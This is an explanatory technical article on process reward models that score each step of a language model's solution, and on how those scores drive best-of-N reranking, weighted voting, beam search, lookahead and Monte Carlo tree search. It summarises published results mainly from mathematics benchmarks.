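# Process reward models as guides for test-time search and reranking

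## What a step verifier is and how it is used at inference time

A process reward model (PRM), or step verifier, is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's solution. At inference time, when the language model is answering questions rather than learning, these scores help pick a good solution from many attempts at the same problem.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a short algebra problem to show how people grade a solution line by line. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a language model attempts the problem four times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ:

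- A: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14, and x = 14.
- B: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 7, and x = 7.
- C: x/(7 − 3x) = 2/5, so 5x = 14 − 6x, and x = 14/11.
- D: the same slip as in B, giving x = 7. But 7/14 is 1/2, not 2/5, so the working goes back, corrects the line to 5x = 6x − 14, and ends at x = 14.

The generator (many papers say "policy model") is the language model that writes the attempts. The budget is the compute it may spend on one problem. Researchers often count this in sampled solutions, so the budget here is four. Only one answer can be submitted. A and D are correct, but there is no answer key at inference time. A majority vote happens to work in this case because 14 appears twice. On harder problems the most common answer is often wrong, so another way to tell good attempts from bad is needed.

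### Coverage, and why it is not enough

Coverage, also called pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. If the generator solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance per attempt (p) | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
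|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 97.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The p in the formula is the chance of success on a single problem, and replacing it with a benchmark's average makes the forecast far too high. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from several models. On a set of competitive programming tasks, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. If p had been 0.02% for every task, coverage with 10,000 samples would have been about 86%. The successes came from a minority of the tasks, and p was close to zero for most of the others.

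Brown and colleagues estimate coverage for different sampling budgets k from one set of N solutions per problem. They count the c correct solutions and compute the chance that a random subset of k solutions contains at least one correct one. This chance is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average it over problems.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one sampled candidate is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.05, coverage with 100 samples is 99.4%. But only about five of those samples are correct, so a candidate picked at random is right 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Drawing more samples improves the submitted answer only if the selection method is better than chance.

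A proof checker can confirm a formal proof, and unit tests can catch most bad code, so on these tasks extra coverage turns fairly directly into solved problems. Ordinary maths questions have no such checker. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, Brown and colleagues found that coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in problems solved by any of their three selection methods (majority voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model) was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, that method still missed an available correct solution on more than half the problems, which is the room for improvement open to a better selector. Their reward model scored whole solutions, so the result doesn't show how well step verifiers would do.

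### Scoring a solution and scoring its steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished solution. Training one takes little effort when an answer key exists. It involves sampling many solutions, marking each by its final answer, and fitting a model to predict the mark. But a solution that uses bad reasoning and reaches the correct answer by luck is marked correct.

A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after every step. The score at step t is f(x, s₁, …, s_t), usually a number between 0 and 1, where x is the problem and s₁ to s_t are the steps so far. A step is normally a line or a paragraph, or a single action when the generator is an agent working in a browser or a codebase. The boundaries are a matter of convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on its own line so that a program could split the text. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*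 (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a typical PRM computes the score at step t without access to anything later, just as a search program has to judge a half-written solution without seeing the rest.

A good outcome reward model gives attempt B a single low score, while a good process reward model gives the step x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 a high score and the step 5x = 6x − 7 a low one, which also shows where the error is.

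### Two things a step score can mean

Researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that estimate whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes this ambiguity in a footnote.

Correctness labels traditionally come from people. Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that someone would have to undo to reach the right solution.

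Both groups had to decide how to label steps after an error. In attempt B, the line x = 7 follows from the false line before it, so it is unclear whether to count it as correct. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first negative step, and Uesato and colleagues marked everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes the convention explicit by labelling the partial solution instead of the isolated step. A partial solution that contains an error stays wrong however it continues, so the verifier only has to find the first error.

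Estimating a partial solution's chance of success requires no human judgement of its steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They have a language model finish a partial solution N times (eight, for their training data) and count how many completions, K, match the answer key. The soft estimate is K/N. The hard estimate is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. A model that learns to predict the soft estimate is a value function, the standard term for a function that estimates the chance of success from a partial solution or other state.

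The two quantities often agree, but the fraction problem shows how they can differ. Suppose that after writing x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 the generator squares both sides. The new line is true, but it leads to 11x² − 168x + 196 = 0, whose roots are 14 and 14/11, and only 14 satisfies the original equation. A weak generator will often make a mistake after this step, so say that two of eight completions end at 14. Now suppose the generator instead writes the false line 5x = 6x − 7, but usually substitutes its answer back into the question, as in attempt D, so that six of eight completions correct the error and end at 14.

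| Latest step | Is it correct? | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Square both sides | yes | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | no | 6/8 = 0.75 |

A correctness verifier scores the squared equation higher than the mistake, and a value function does the reverse. The counts are invented, but both situations occur in practice. In the first phase of data collection, Lightman and colleagues extended solutions from steps that annotators had approved, and many solutions stalled in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that completions can reach correct answers from incorrect steps and incorrect answers from correct ones. *GenPRM* (2025) adds that on hard problems the completing model may fail even when it starts from a sound step, in which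 case the estimate wrongly marks that step as bad.

A success estimate therefore depends on which generator finishes the solution. Squaring both sides doesn't hurt a strong generator's chance of success but lowers a weak one's, even though the step's correctness is the same for both. The estimate can also fall at a mistake and rise again when the mistake is repaired, as may happen in attempt D. A first-error label instead marks the repaired line and the correct answer after it as wrong.

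Estimates from counting completions are also noisy. If the true chance is 0.5, eight completions give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Li and colleagues object that standard training treats K/N as exact, and they train a PRM that outputs both a score and a measure of its reliability. Hard estimates have a different problem, which is that they pass more wrong steps as the number of completions grows. By the coverage formula, a wrong step from which the model recovers one time in ten passes as good with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, after four completions, and 57% after eight. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard estimates matched the human labels 86% of the time with four completions but less often with more, which they attributed to false positives.

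Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on about 264,000 samples with human step labels and another on 860,000 samples with labels derived from completions. The human-labelled model was better at finding the first wrong step, with an F1 score of 56.5 against 40.1. F1 here balances catching flawed solutions against accepting sound ones. The completion-labelled model was slightly better at choosing among eight finished solutions, at 65.9% against 64.9%. A one-point gap is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if each verifier is best at what its labels measure.

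Uesato and colleagues, however, found that on grade-school word problems, their reward models trained only on final answers gave step scores that agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels themselves. They warn that this may be specific to the dataset. In short arithmetic problems, an early mistake may nearly always lead to a wrong answer, so step correctness and final-answer correctness almost coincide and a model can learn one from the other. The two can differ more often on longer problems and when the generator checks its own work.

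### Two places to use the scores

The simpler way to use a step verifier is best-of-N, which scores finished solutions. The generator writes N complete attempts, the verifier scores every step of each, and some rule combines the step scores into one number per attempt. The attempt with the highest number becomes the final answer. This method doesn't change how the generator works, and the verifier scores all the steps of a solution in a single pass.

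The other use is to steer generation while it runs. The generator writes one step of each of several solutions and pauses, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and a search algorithm such as beam search drops the weak ones and extends the rest. Best-of-N generates all of Attempt C even though it went wrong in its first line, while a steered search can stop there and use the remaining compute on other attempts.

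However, verifier errors do more damage in a steered search than in best-of-N, where a wrongly low score rules out only one candidate. In a steered search, a wrongly low score on the second line removes every solution that would have continued from that line, and later scores can't restore them.

The two meanings also differ in how well they suit the two uses. A value function suits steering because it estimates which partial solutions are worth finishing. If its estimates were exact, the chance of success after the next step, averaged over the steps the generator might write, would equal the current chance, so picking a step with an above-average score would always improve the odds. A pure correctness score is less useful for steering because it doesn't separate equally valid steps, such as squaring both sides and cross-multiplying, even when one is more likely to lead to a solution. Once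 a solution is complete, its chance of success is just whether the final answer is right. A correctness score can then add information by marking down a right answer that rests on bad reasoning.

### Where the idea came from

Reranking with a trained verifier goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps each. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and submitted the one their verifier ranked highest, which helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The verifier was trained only on whether final answers were correct, but it made a prediction after every token, so it already scored unfinished solutions. They described it as a token-level value function.

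In 2022, Uesato and colleagues collected human labels for 9,856 individual steps across 1,560 solutions. They also tried reranking after each step instead of at the end, but dropped it when the rate of wrong final answers rose by one to two percentage points. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues labelled about 800,000 steps and released the data as PRM800K, but they still used the scores only to rank finished solutions. At the end of that year, *Math-Shepherd* removed the need for human annotators.

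Guided search over partial solutions also became popular in 2023. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) traces it to systems such as Tree of Thoughts, in which a prompted language model, rather than a trained verifier, rates the branches. Trained PRMs took on this role a little later. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a progression from reranking towards verifiers that direct the search. Long reasoning chains, in which one model checks and revises its own work without an outside verifier, have since become the usual way to use inference compute. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) already listed long chains of thought first among common approaches.

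## Choosing among finished solutions with step scores

After the generator writes N complete solutions and the verifier scores every step, selecting an answer requires choosing how to combine each solution's step scores into one score and how to use the resulting scores. One option is to take the answer from the highest-scoring solution. Another is to combine the scores of solutions that share a final answer, then take the answer with the highest combined score. These choices can change the selected answer, and with some verifiers they change accuracy by several points.

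### From step scores to a solution score

Researchers mostly use four rules to combine step scores: the product, the minimum, the mean, and the last step's score. The rules differ most on long solutions. In this table, a sound step scores 0.95, and a flawed step before the last one scores 0.05.

| Rule | 5 sound steps | 40 sound steps | 5 steps, one flawed | 40 steps, one flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
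| Product | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The product has the clearest justification. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and they multiply the step scores to get it. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all T steps correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1 correct) × … × P(step T correct, given all earlier steps correct).

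Multiplying the step scores is right if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. The training labels fit this interpretation because every labelled step follows only correct steps.

Multiplying step scores is misleading when each score describes the whole partial solution, as a value function's does. Suppose step 2 is doubtful and lowers the chance of success from 1.0 to 0.6, and steps 3 and 4 are routine. An accurate value function scores the four steps 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The chance of success is still 0.6 after step 4, but the product is 0.216 because multiplying the scores counts the doubt about step 2 three times.

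Long solutions have more chances to go wrong, so some penalty for length is fair. But if the scores of sound steps never quite reach 1, the penalty can far exceed the real risk of error. The product also depends on how a solution is divided into steps. If a generator writes one line as two, and each scores 0.95, the product drops from 0.95 to 0.90 with no change in the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product has a slight bias against solutions with more steps. They also tried the minimum step score, which made only a minor difference to accuracy.

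Taking the minimum step score rates a solution by its worst step. This suits mathematics, where one false line usually invalidates a proof. The rule doesn't directly penalize length, but it is sensitive to mistaken low scores, and long solutions tend to contain more of them. If a verifier wrongly scores a sound step below 0.5 one time in twenty, a flawless 10-step solution has a 40% chance of containing at least one such score, and a flawless 40-step solution has an 87% chance.

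Averaging step scores almost eliminates the effect of a stray low score, but it does so even when the low score marks a real error. Using the mean amounts to assuming that good steps can make up for a bad one. In the table, a 40-step solution with a fatal mistake gets 0.93, higher than a flawless solution whose steps all score 0.90.

The last-step rule depends on the final step's score reflecting everything relevant in the earlier steps. That is reasonable if the verifier is a value function, and it makes a PRM work much like an outcome reward model. The minimum and the product keep penalising attempt D in the fraction problem for a mistake it later repairs, but the last-step rule does not. However, if the verifier scores each step only on whether it follows from the previous ones, a last line that correctly copies down a wrong result can score 0.95.

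With a perfect verifier of partial solutions, the minimum and the last step would give the same number, because a partial solution that contains an error stays wrong. Real verifiers are less tidy. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, print step scores for several solutions that a PRM misjudged. One solution correctly simplifies √242 to 11√2, and its steps score 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.53 and 0.46. The mean is 0.72, the minimum and the last step are both 0.46, and the product is 0.16. Another solution mistakes one side of a right triangle for the hypotenuse and gets a wrong length. None of its steps scores below 0.90, so every rule rates it above the correct simplification. (The two solve different problems and would never compete, but a wrong solution with scores like these would beat most correct rivals.)

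Liu and colleagues also found that a step's length can affect its score. Two solutions to a puzzle about gold coins both reach the correct answer, 203. The last step scores 0.68 in the solution where it is 31 tokens long, and 0.12 in the one where it is 283 tokens long. The last-step rule uses these scores for the whole solutions, so the bias carries over in full.

### Three solutions and two answers

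Suppose a generator writes three solutions to a problem. Solution A reaches 12, and B and C reach 15.

| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Last step | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.487 |
| B | 15 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.410 |
| C | 15 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.402 |

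Best-of-N submits the solution with the highest score. Scoring each solution by its minimum step score selects B, whose answer is 15, because A has a weak third step. Scoring by the last step, the mean or the product selects A, whose answer is 12.

A majority vote ignores the scores and counts final answers, so 15 wins by two to one. Agreement between two solutions is evidence that both are right, because there are many ways to be wrong and independent mistakes seldom lead to the same number. The evidence is weaker when the generator tends to make one particular mistake, since the same wrong answer then recurs.

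Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and submits the answer with the largest total. With last-step scores, 15 gets 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65 and 12 gets 0.95, so the method submits 15. The other scoring rules give the same result, with totals of 1.50 to 0.60 for the minimum, 1.60 to 0.85 for the mean and 0.81 to 0.49 for the product. An answer that only one solution reaches can total at most 1, so it can't beat an answer shared by two solutions if their scores add up to at least 1.

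In weighted best-of-N, the total for an answer equals the number of solutions that reach it times their average score. The method therefore resists a single wrongly high score, but it can also reject a correct answer that the generator rarely finds. Any form of voting also needs a way to recognise equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, which is manageable for short mathematical answers but hard for proofs or essays, where ordinary best-of-N still works.

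### What the scores add in mathematics

Step verifiers became popular because of a 2023 result from Lightman and colleagues, who sampled 1,860 solutions for each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH. Choosing the solution their PRM scored highest solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. Weighted best-of-N was not noticeably better than picking the single highest-scoring solution.

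The two reward models learned from different data, so these figures alone don't show that step labels caused the difference. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of random samples. For the PRM, the researchers had selected wrong solutions that looked convincing. To separate these factors, they ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced human annotators. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three series of reward models on the same solutions. One series learned from the large PRM's step labels, another from its label for each whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer.

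When these models chose the best of 500 solutions, those trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Training on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions also worked better than training on labels from checking final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which final-answer checking labels as correct.

A further test used 234 questions from recent American school exams and competitions that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question.

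| Exam | Questions | PRM | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The outcome model scored lower than majority voting on all three AP exams but 16 points higher on the AMC, a harder mathematics competition. This fits with voting being weak on hard problems. On easier ones the majority is usually right, so a mediocre verifier tends to lower the score when it overrules the vote. The PRM beat voting on both the AP exams and the AMC, although a five-point lead on an exam of 45 to 60 questions is only two or three questions.

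Later generators left less for the verifier to do. Liu and colleagues compared rules on the same 500-problem subset, using two open PRMs of about 7 billion parameters. Majority voting solved 86.8% of the problems in the runs with Skywork-PRM-7B and 87.6% in the runs with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The other rules gave these results:

| Solution score | Skywork, highest score | Skywork, weighted | Qwen, highest score | Qwen, weighted |
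|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 83.0 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Last step | 84.4 | 87.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Mean | 85.8 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 87.6 |

With the Skywork verifier, choosing the solution whose lowest step score is highest solves 19 fewer of the 500 problems than a majority vote, a drop of 3.8 points. Weighted voting does nearly as well as the majority vote. With the Qwen verifier, every rule scores between 87.4% and 87.8%, a difference of two problems.

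Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. The developers of the Qwen verifier used another language model to check the step labels, which removed wrong steps labelled "correct". Labelling by completions easily produces such errors, and a verifier trained on them learns to give some wrong steps high scores. Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to this because it selects only the top-ranked solution.

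A few bad scores can make best-of-N fail where weighted voting succeeds. Suppose 44 of 64 solutions to a problem are correct and score about 0.90, and each of the 20 wrong ones has a 5% chance of scoring 0.99 by mistake. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and in that case best-of-N submits a wrong answer. Weighted voting still picks the correct answer, whose scores total about 39.6, because the wrong solutions total less than 20 even if they all agree and all score 0.99. Cleaner labels lower that 5% chance, so the choice of rule matters less.

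This explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't separate it from other explanations. Both verifiers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which suggests that the training data made the difference, but the data differed in more than the filtering. Part of the Skywork data came from a fine-tuned Llama-2 model, while the Qwen data came entirely from Qwen models, so the two verifiers were trained on different styles of solution. The two majority-vote figures also differ by four problems, even though a majority vote uses no step scores, so the columns probably come from different sets of candidates. The small gain over voting is harder to dismiss, since even the best rule for each verifier beats a majority vote by only one problem.

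### Step scores outside mathematics

Most evidence for reranking with step scores comes from mathematics, where a false line usually leads to a false answer and large sets of human step labels exist. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advantage of step scores holds in other subjects. They compared four types of reward model, all using the same underlying models. An outcome reward model and a PRM output scores directly, while generative versions of both wrote out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. The PRM that scored directly used its lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

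In mathematics, they trained on PRM800K and chose among 16 solutions per problem. For the wider test, they used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 categories, including law, history, health and engineering. The training set had 5,750 questions with 84,098 solutions, and the test set had 2,063 questions with up to 128 solutions each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct marked the first bad step in each. The last column of the table gives the correlation, across subjects, between the average number of steps in a solution and the verifier's gain over a majority vote.

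| Verifier | Best-of-N in mathematics | Best-of-N across 14 subjects | Correlation of gain with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | behind the PRM | level with the PRM | 0.316 |
| PRM | ahead of the outcome reward model | level with the outcome reward model | −0.058 |
| Generative outcome reward model | best, by a small margin | best | 0.399 |
| Generative PRM | close second | not competitive | −0.608 |

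In mathematics, the PRM outperformed the outcome reward model, as it usually does. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base, the outcome reward model did worse than a majority vote. Across the 14 subjects, the PRM no longer outperformed the outcome reward model. The pattern was the same when four other generators, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, wrote the solutions.

Lee and colleagues blame long solutions for part of this. Their argument uses the product rule. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the solution score is the sum of the errors at each step. If the random error at each step has variance of at least σ², and errors at different steps cancel only to a limited degree, measured by a constant γ, then

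expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2γ) × T

for a solution of T steps, where σ² is larger than 2γ. As an illustration, take independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step. After 4 steps the typical error in the logarithm is 0.2, so the score is off by a factor of about 1.2. After 36 steps it is 0.6, a factor of about 1.8. The ranking of long solutions then depends more on noise.

They also derive a limit for outcome reward models that doesn't grow with length, but they assume that the random error of a single overall score has a ceiling regardless of length. That assumption is most of what they want to show, and a long solution could well be harder to judge as a whole too. The theorem also concerns the product of the step scores, while the experiments used the minimum. Errors don't add up in the same way under the minimum, although a long solution still has more chances of a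 stray low score.

The measurements give the argument some support. Both kinds of PRM got worse at judging whether the final answer was right as the number of steps rose, and the outcome models declined less. The correlations are weaker evidence because, with only 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the generative PRM's correlation is that large. The other three are smaller, and the ordinary PRM's, at −0.058, is practically zero.

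PRMs were also particularly bad at judging solutions that recover from a mistake. In ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with marked errors, 15.3% of the solutions have at least one wrong step but a right final answer. When the base model grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the outcome models judged these solutions better and the PRMs judged them worse. To test whether the outcome models had simply memorised answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome models' performance fell sharply, which shows that they use the reasoning.

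If the purpose is to check steps, a verifier is right to give a low score to a solution that contains a wrong step but reaches the right final answer. The benchmark counts that low score as a mistake because the final answer is right. On ten-option questions, some flawed solutions will also reach the right letter by luck. A test that checks only final answers favours verifiers trained on final answers, which is fair if final answers are all the user needs.

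People labelled the steps in PRM800K, but a language model labelled those in the 14-subject test, so label quality changed along with the subject. The outcome labels came from the answer key and stayed accurate. To test the effect of label errors, Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels at random, and the ordinary PRM deteriorated quickly. The tie outside mathematics may therefore reflect poor step labels as much as anything about law or history. Expert step labels in those subjects would settle the question, but they are expensive.

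The generative PRM was also at a disadvantage in its training data. Lee and colleagues kept a written check only if its verdicts agreed with the labels. For the generative PRM, this meant agreement on every step up to the first error, which is hard to achieve on a long solution. The filter left 94,156 checks for the generative PRM and 171,780 for the generative outcome model, and the generative PRM's set contained too few long solutions. The generative PRM tended to gain less over a majority vote in subjects where its training lengths differed more from the test lengths (correlation −0.625). Collecting training data differently might therefore reduce its deficit.

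Lee and colleagues recommend ordinary PRMs when solutions are short, labels are clean and answers are needed quickly. They recommend outcome models when solutions are long or labels are noisy. They ran the 14-subject experiments only once and trained small add-on adapters instead of whole models, so small differences between verifiers deserve little weight.

### Scoring the candidates together

All these verifiers score one solution at a time, and the other candidates matter only through a count or a sum. The mixed results of weighted voting suggest that a fixed formula is a crude way to use the other candidates. Weighted voting improved poor results from the Skywork verifier but made no noticeable difference in Lightman and colleagues' experiments. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B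 on all five of their mathematics benchmarks.

How often the generator is right probably explains much of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' runs, a majority vote already solved about 87% of the problems, so giving extra weight to common answers mostly helped. Kim and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on mostly harder problems, and a majority vote was the worst method on every benchmark. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer, so a wrong answer that appears ten times with an average score of 0.3 (a total of 3.0) beats a correct answer that appears three times with an average of 0.9 (a total of 2.7). In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, only one of 16 solutions was correct. A small verifier ranked it first, but weighted voting moved it down because no other solution agreed with it.

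Their alternative, the Multi-Sequence Verifier, learns from data how much agreement is worth. It works on the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the generator computes for each token as it writes. The procedure has four stages:

1. Take the last-layer hidden states of the final-answer tokens from all N solutions, and tag each with the solution it came from.
2. Pass them through one transformer layer that compares tokens within a solution, across all solutions, and across solutions whose answers are equivalent. Training sets how much weight each comparison gets.
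3. Add the share of solutions that agree with each answer as an extra input, and compute a raw score for the chance that the answer is correct.
4. Average the raw scores of equivalent answers, convert them to probabilities and submit the answer with the highest one.

Because the last stage averages instead of adding, an answer doesn't automatically score higher for appearing often. Agreement affects the score only to the extent that the model learned in training to treat it as informative. The model is an outcome verifier because it learns from final-answer labels and gives no step scores, but it can compare candidates.

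With 64 candidates on AMC12 problems, the joint verifier reached 58.7%, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative, the 7-billion-parameter PRM. The benchmark has 134 problems, so the lead is about five problems, averaged over five runs. The joint verifier also had an advantage because it was trained on solutions from the same generator, while the PRM was not. A fairer comparison is with a version that has the same design and training but scores each solution separately. That version was no better than a simple two-layer network at estimating whether answers were correct, so the gain seems to come from scoring the candidates together.

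The verifier also depends less on recognising equal answers than weighted voting does. Kim and colleagues replaced the program that checks whether two answers match with random guesses, and retrained the verifier with them. Its accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%. The accuracy of weighted voting with the small single-solution verifier fell from 32.1% to 24.6%, roughly what the generator achieves with one attempt.

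A language model can also compare candidates directly if its prompt contains all of them. Kim and colleagues tested this method, called GenSelect, with 16 solutions per problem on AIME, another school competition. It scored 35.6%, compared with 46.2% for the joint verifier, and took about 130 seconds per group, compared with the verifier's 0.006. But the same 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the solutions, and a stronger judge might do much better.

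The joint verifier's advantage was consistent only with about 16 or more candidates, and Kim and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. It also needs the generator's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. In another version, the generator writes 64 solutions in parallel and gives provisional answers along the way. The verifier scores these answers before the solutions are complete, and all generation stops as soon as one answer passes a set score. On MATH, this matched the best accuracy of the single-solution verifiers with less than half the tokens.

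## Searching step by step with beam search and lookahead

Beam search is the simplest method that uses step scores to steer generation. Lookahead search and Monte Carlo tree search use more compute to choose each step.

### Beam search

Beam search has two settings: N, the number of partial solutions the verifier scores in each round, and M, the number of ways the generator continues each survivor. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, run it as follows:

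1. The generator writes N first steps independently.
2. The PRM scores each partial solution.
3. The program keeps the N/M partial solutions with the highest scores and deletes the others.
4. The generator writes M alternative next steps for each survivor, which brings the number of partial solutions back to N.
5. The program repeats stages 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed.
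6. Weighted best-of-N chooses an answer from the N finished candidates, with the last step's score as the score of the solution.

Take N = 16 and M = 4. The generator writes sixteen first steps, the PRM scores all sixteen, and the four best survive. The generator then continues each of these in four ways. With invented scores, the second round might look like this:

| Surviving first step | Its score | Scores of its four continuations |
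|---|---|---|
| P | 0.91 | 0.93, 0.90, 0.41, 0.12 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.91, 0.38 |
| R | 0.88 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.66, 0.30 |
| S | 0.86 | 0.85, 0.60, 0.22, 0.20 |

The search ranks all sixteen continuations together and keeps the best four, three from Q and one from P, which score 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91. It drops R and S, although R's first step scored only 0.02 less than Q's. After a few more rounds, all sixteen candidates may share the same opening.

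M controls how hard the search prunes. With M = 1, every partial solution survives and the method is the same as best-of-N. With M = N, only one survives each round. Snell and colleagues tried M = 4 and M = √N, which at N = 256 keep 64 and 16 partial solutions per round, respectively. They call M the "beam width", but many other papers use that term for the number of survivors, so a beam width of 4 may refer to searches of very different sizes in different papers.

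The generator writes N new steps in each round. A search of T rounds therefore produces N × T steps, the same number as best-of-N with N solutions of T steps each, and Snell and colleagues count both methods as using N samples. This count excludes the verifier's compute and the waiting time between rounds. Each round must wait for the generator to finish the slowest step of the previous round and for the PRM to score it.

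### Lookahead search

A step can look fine but lead to difficulty later. In the fraction problem, squaring both sides gives a true equation, and the difficulty appears only in the quadratic that follows. Lookahead search is meant to catch such steps by scoring each one on what comes after it.

For each of the N candidate steps, the generator writes up to k further steps, stopping early if the solution ends. It does this at temperature 0, always taking the most probable next token, so that chance affects the result less. The PRM's score at the end of this continuation determines whether the search keeps the candidate step. Everything else works as in beam search, which is the special case k = 0.

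Each round now produces N candidate steps and up to k × N simulated ones, so Snell and colleagues count lookahead search as using N × (k + 1) samples. With N = 64 and k = 3, that is 64 × 4 = 256 samples. With the same number of samples, beam search could compare 256 partial solutions per round instead of 64.

If the PRM were an exact value function, lookahead would not be worthwhile, because a single simulated continuation could not make the current step's score more accurate. Lookahead helps only if the PRM judges later steps more accurately than earlier ones and this improvement outweighs the loss of three quarters of the candidates.

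### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search and lookahead search never return to a step they have deleted. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method long used in game-playing programs, can. It stores every partial solution as a node in a tree, together with the number of times the search has visited it and the average score of those visits. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, set out the version common in work on language models:

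1. **Selection.** Starting from the problem statement, the search moves down the tree, choosing one child at each node, until it reaches a node without children.
2. **Expansion.** The generator writes several next steps from that node.
3. **Evaluation.** The search continues from a new node to a complete solution, taking the step with the highest PRM score each time.
4. **Backing up.** The search adds the resulting score to the record of every node on the path and raises each visit count by one.

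The search can evaluate a partial solution without completing it. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) uses the PRM's score for the partial solution as its value and backs up that score directly.

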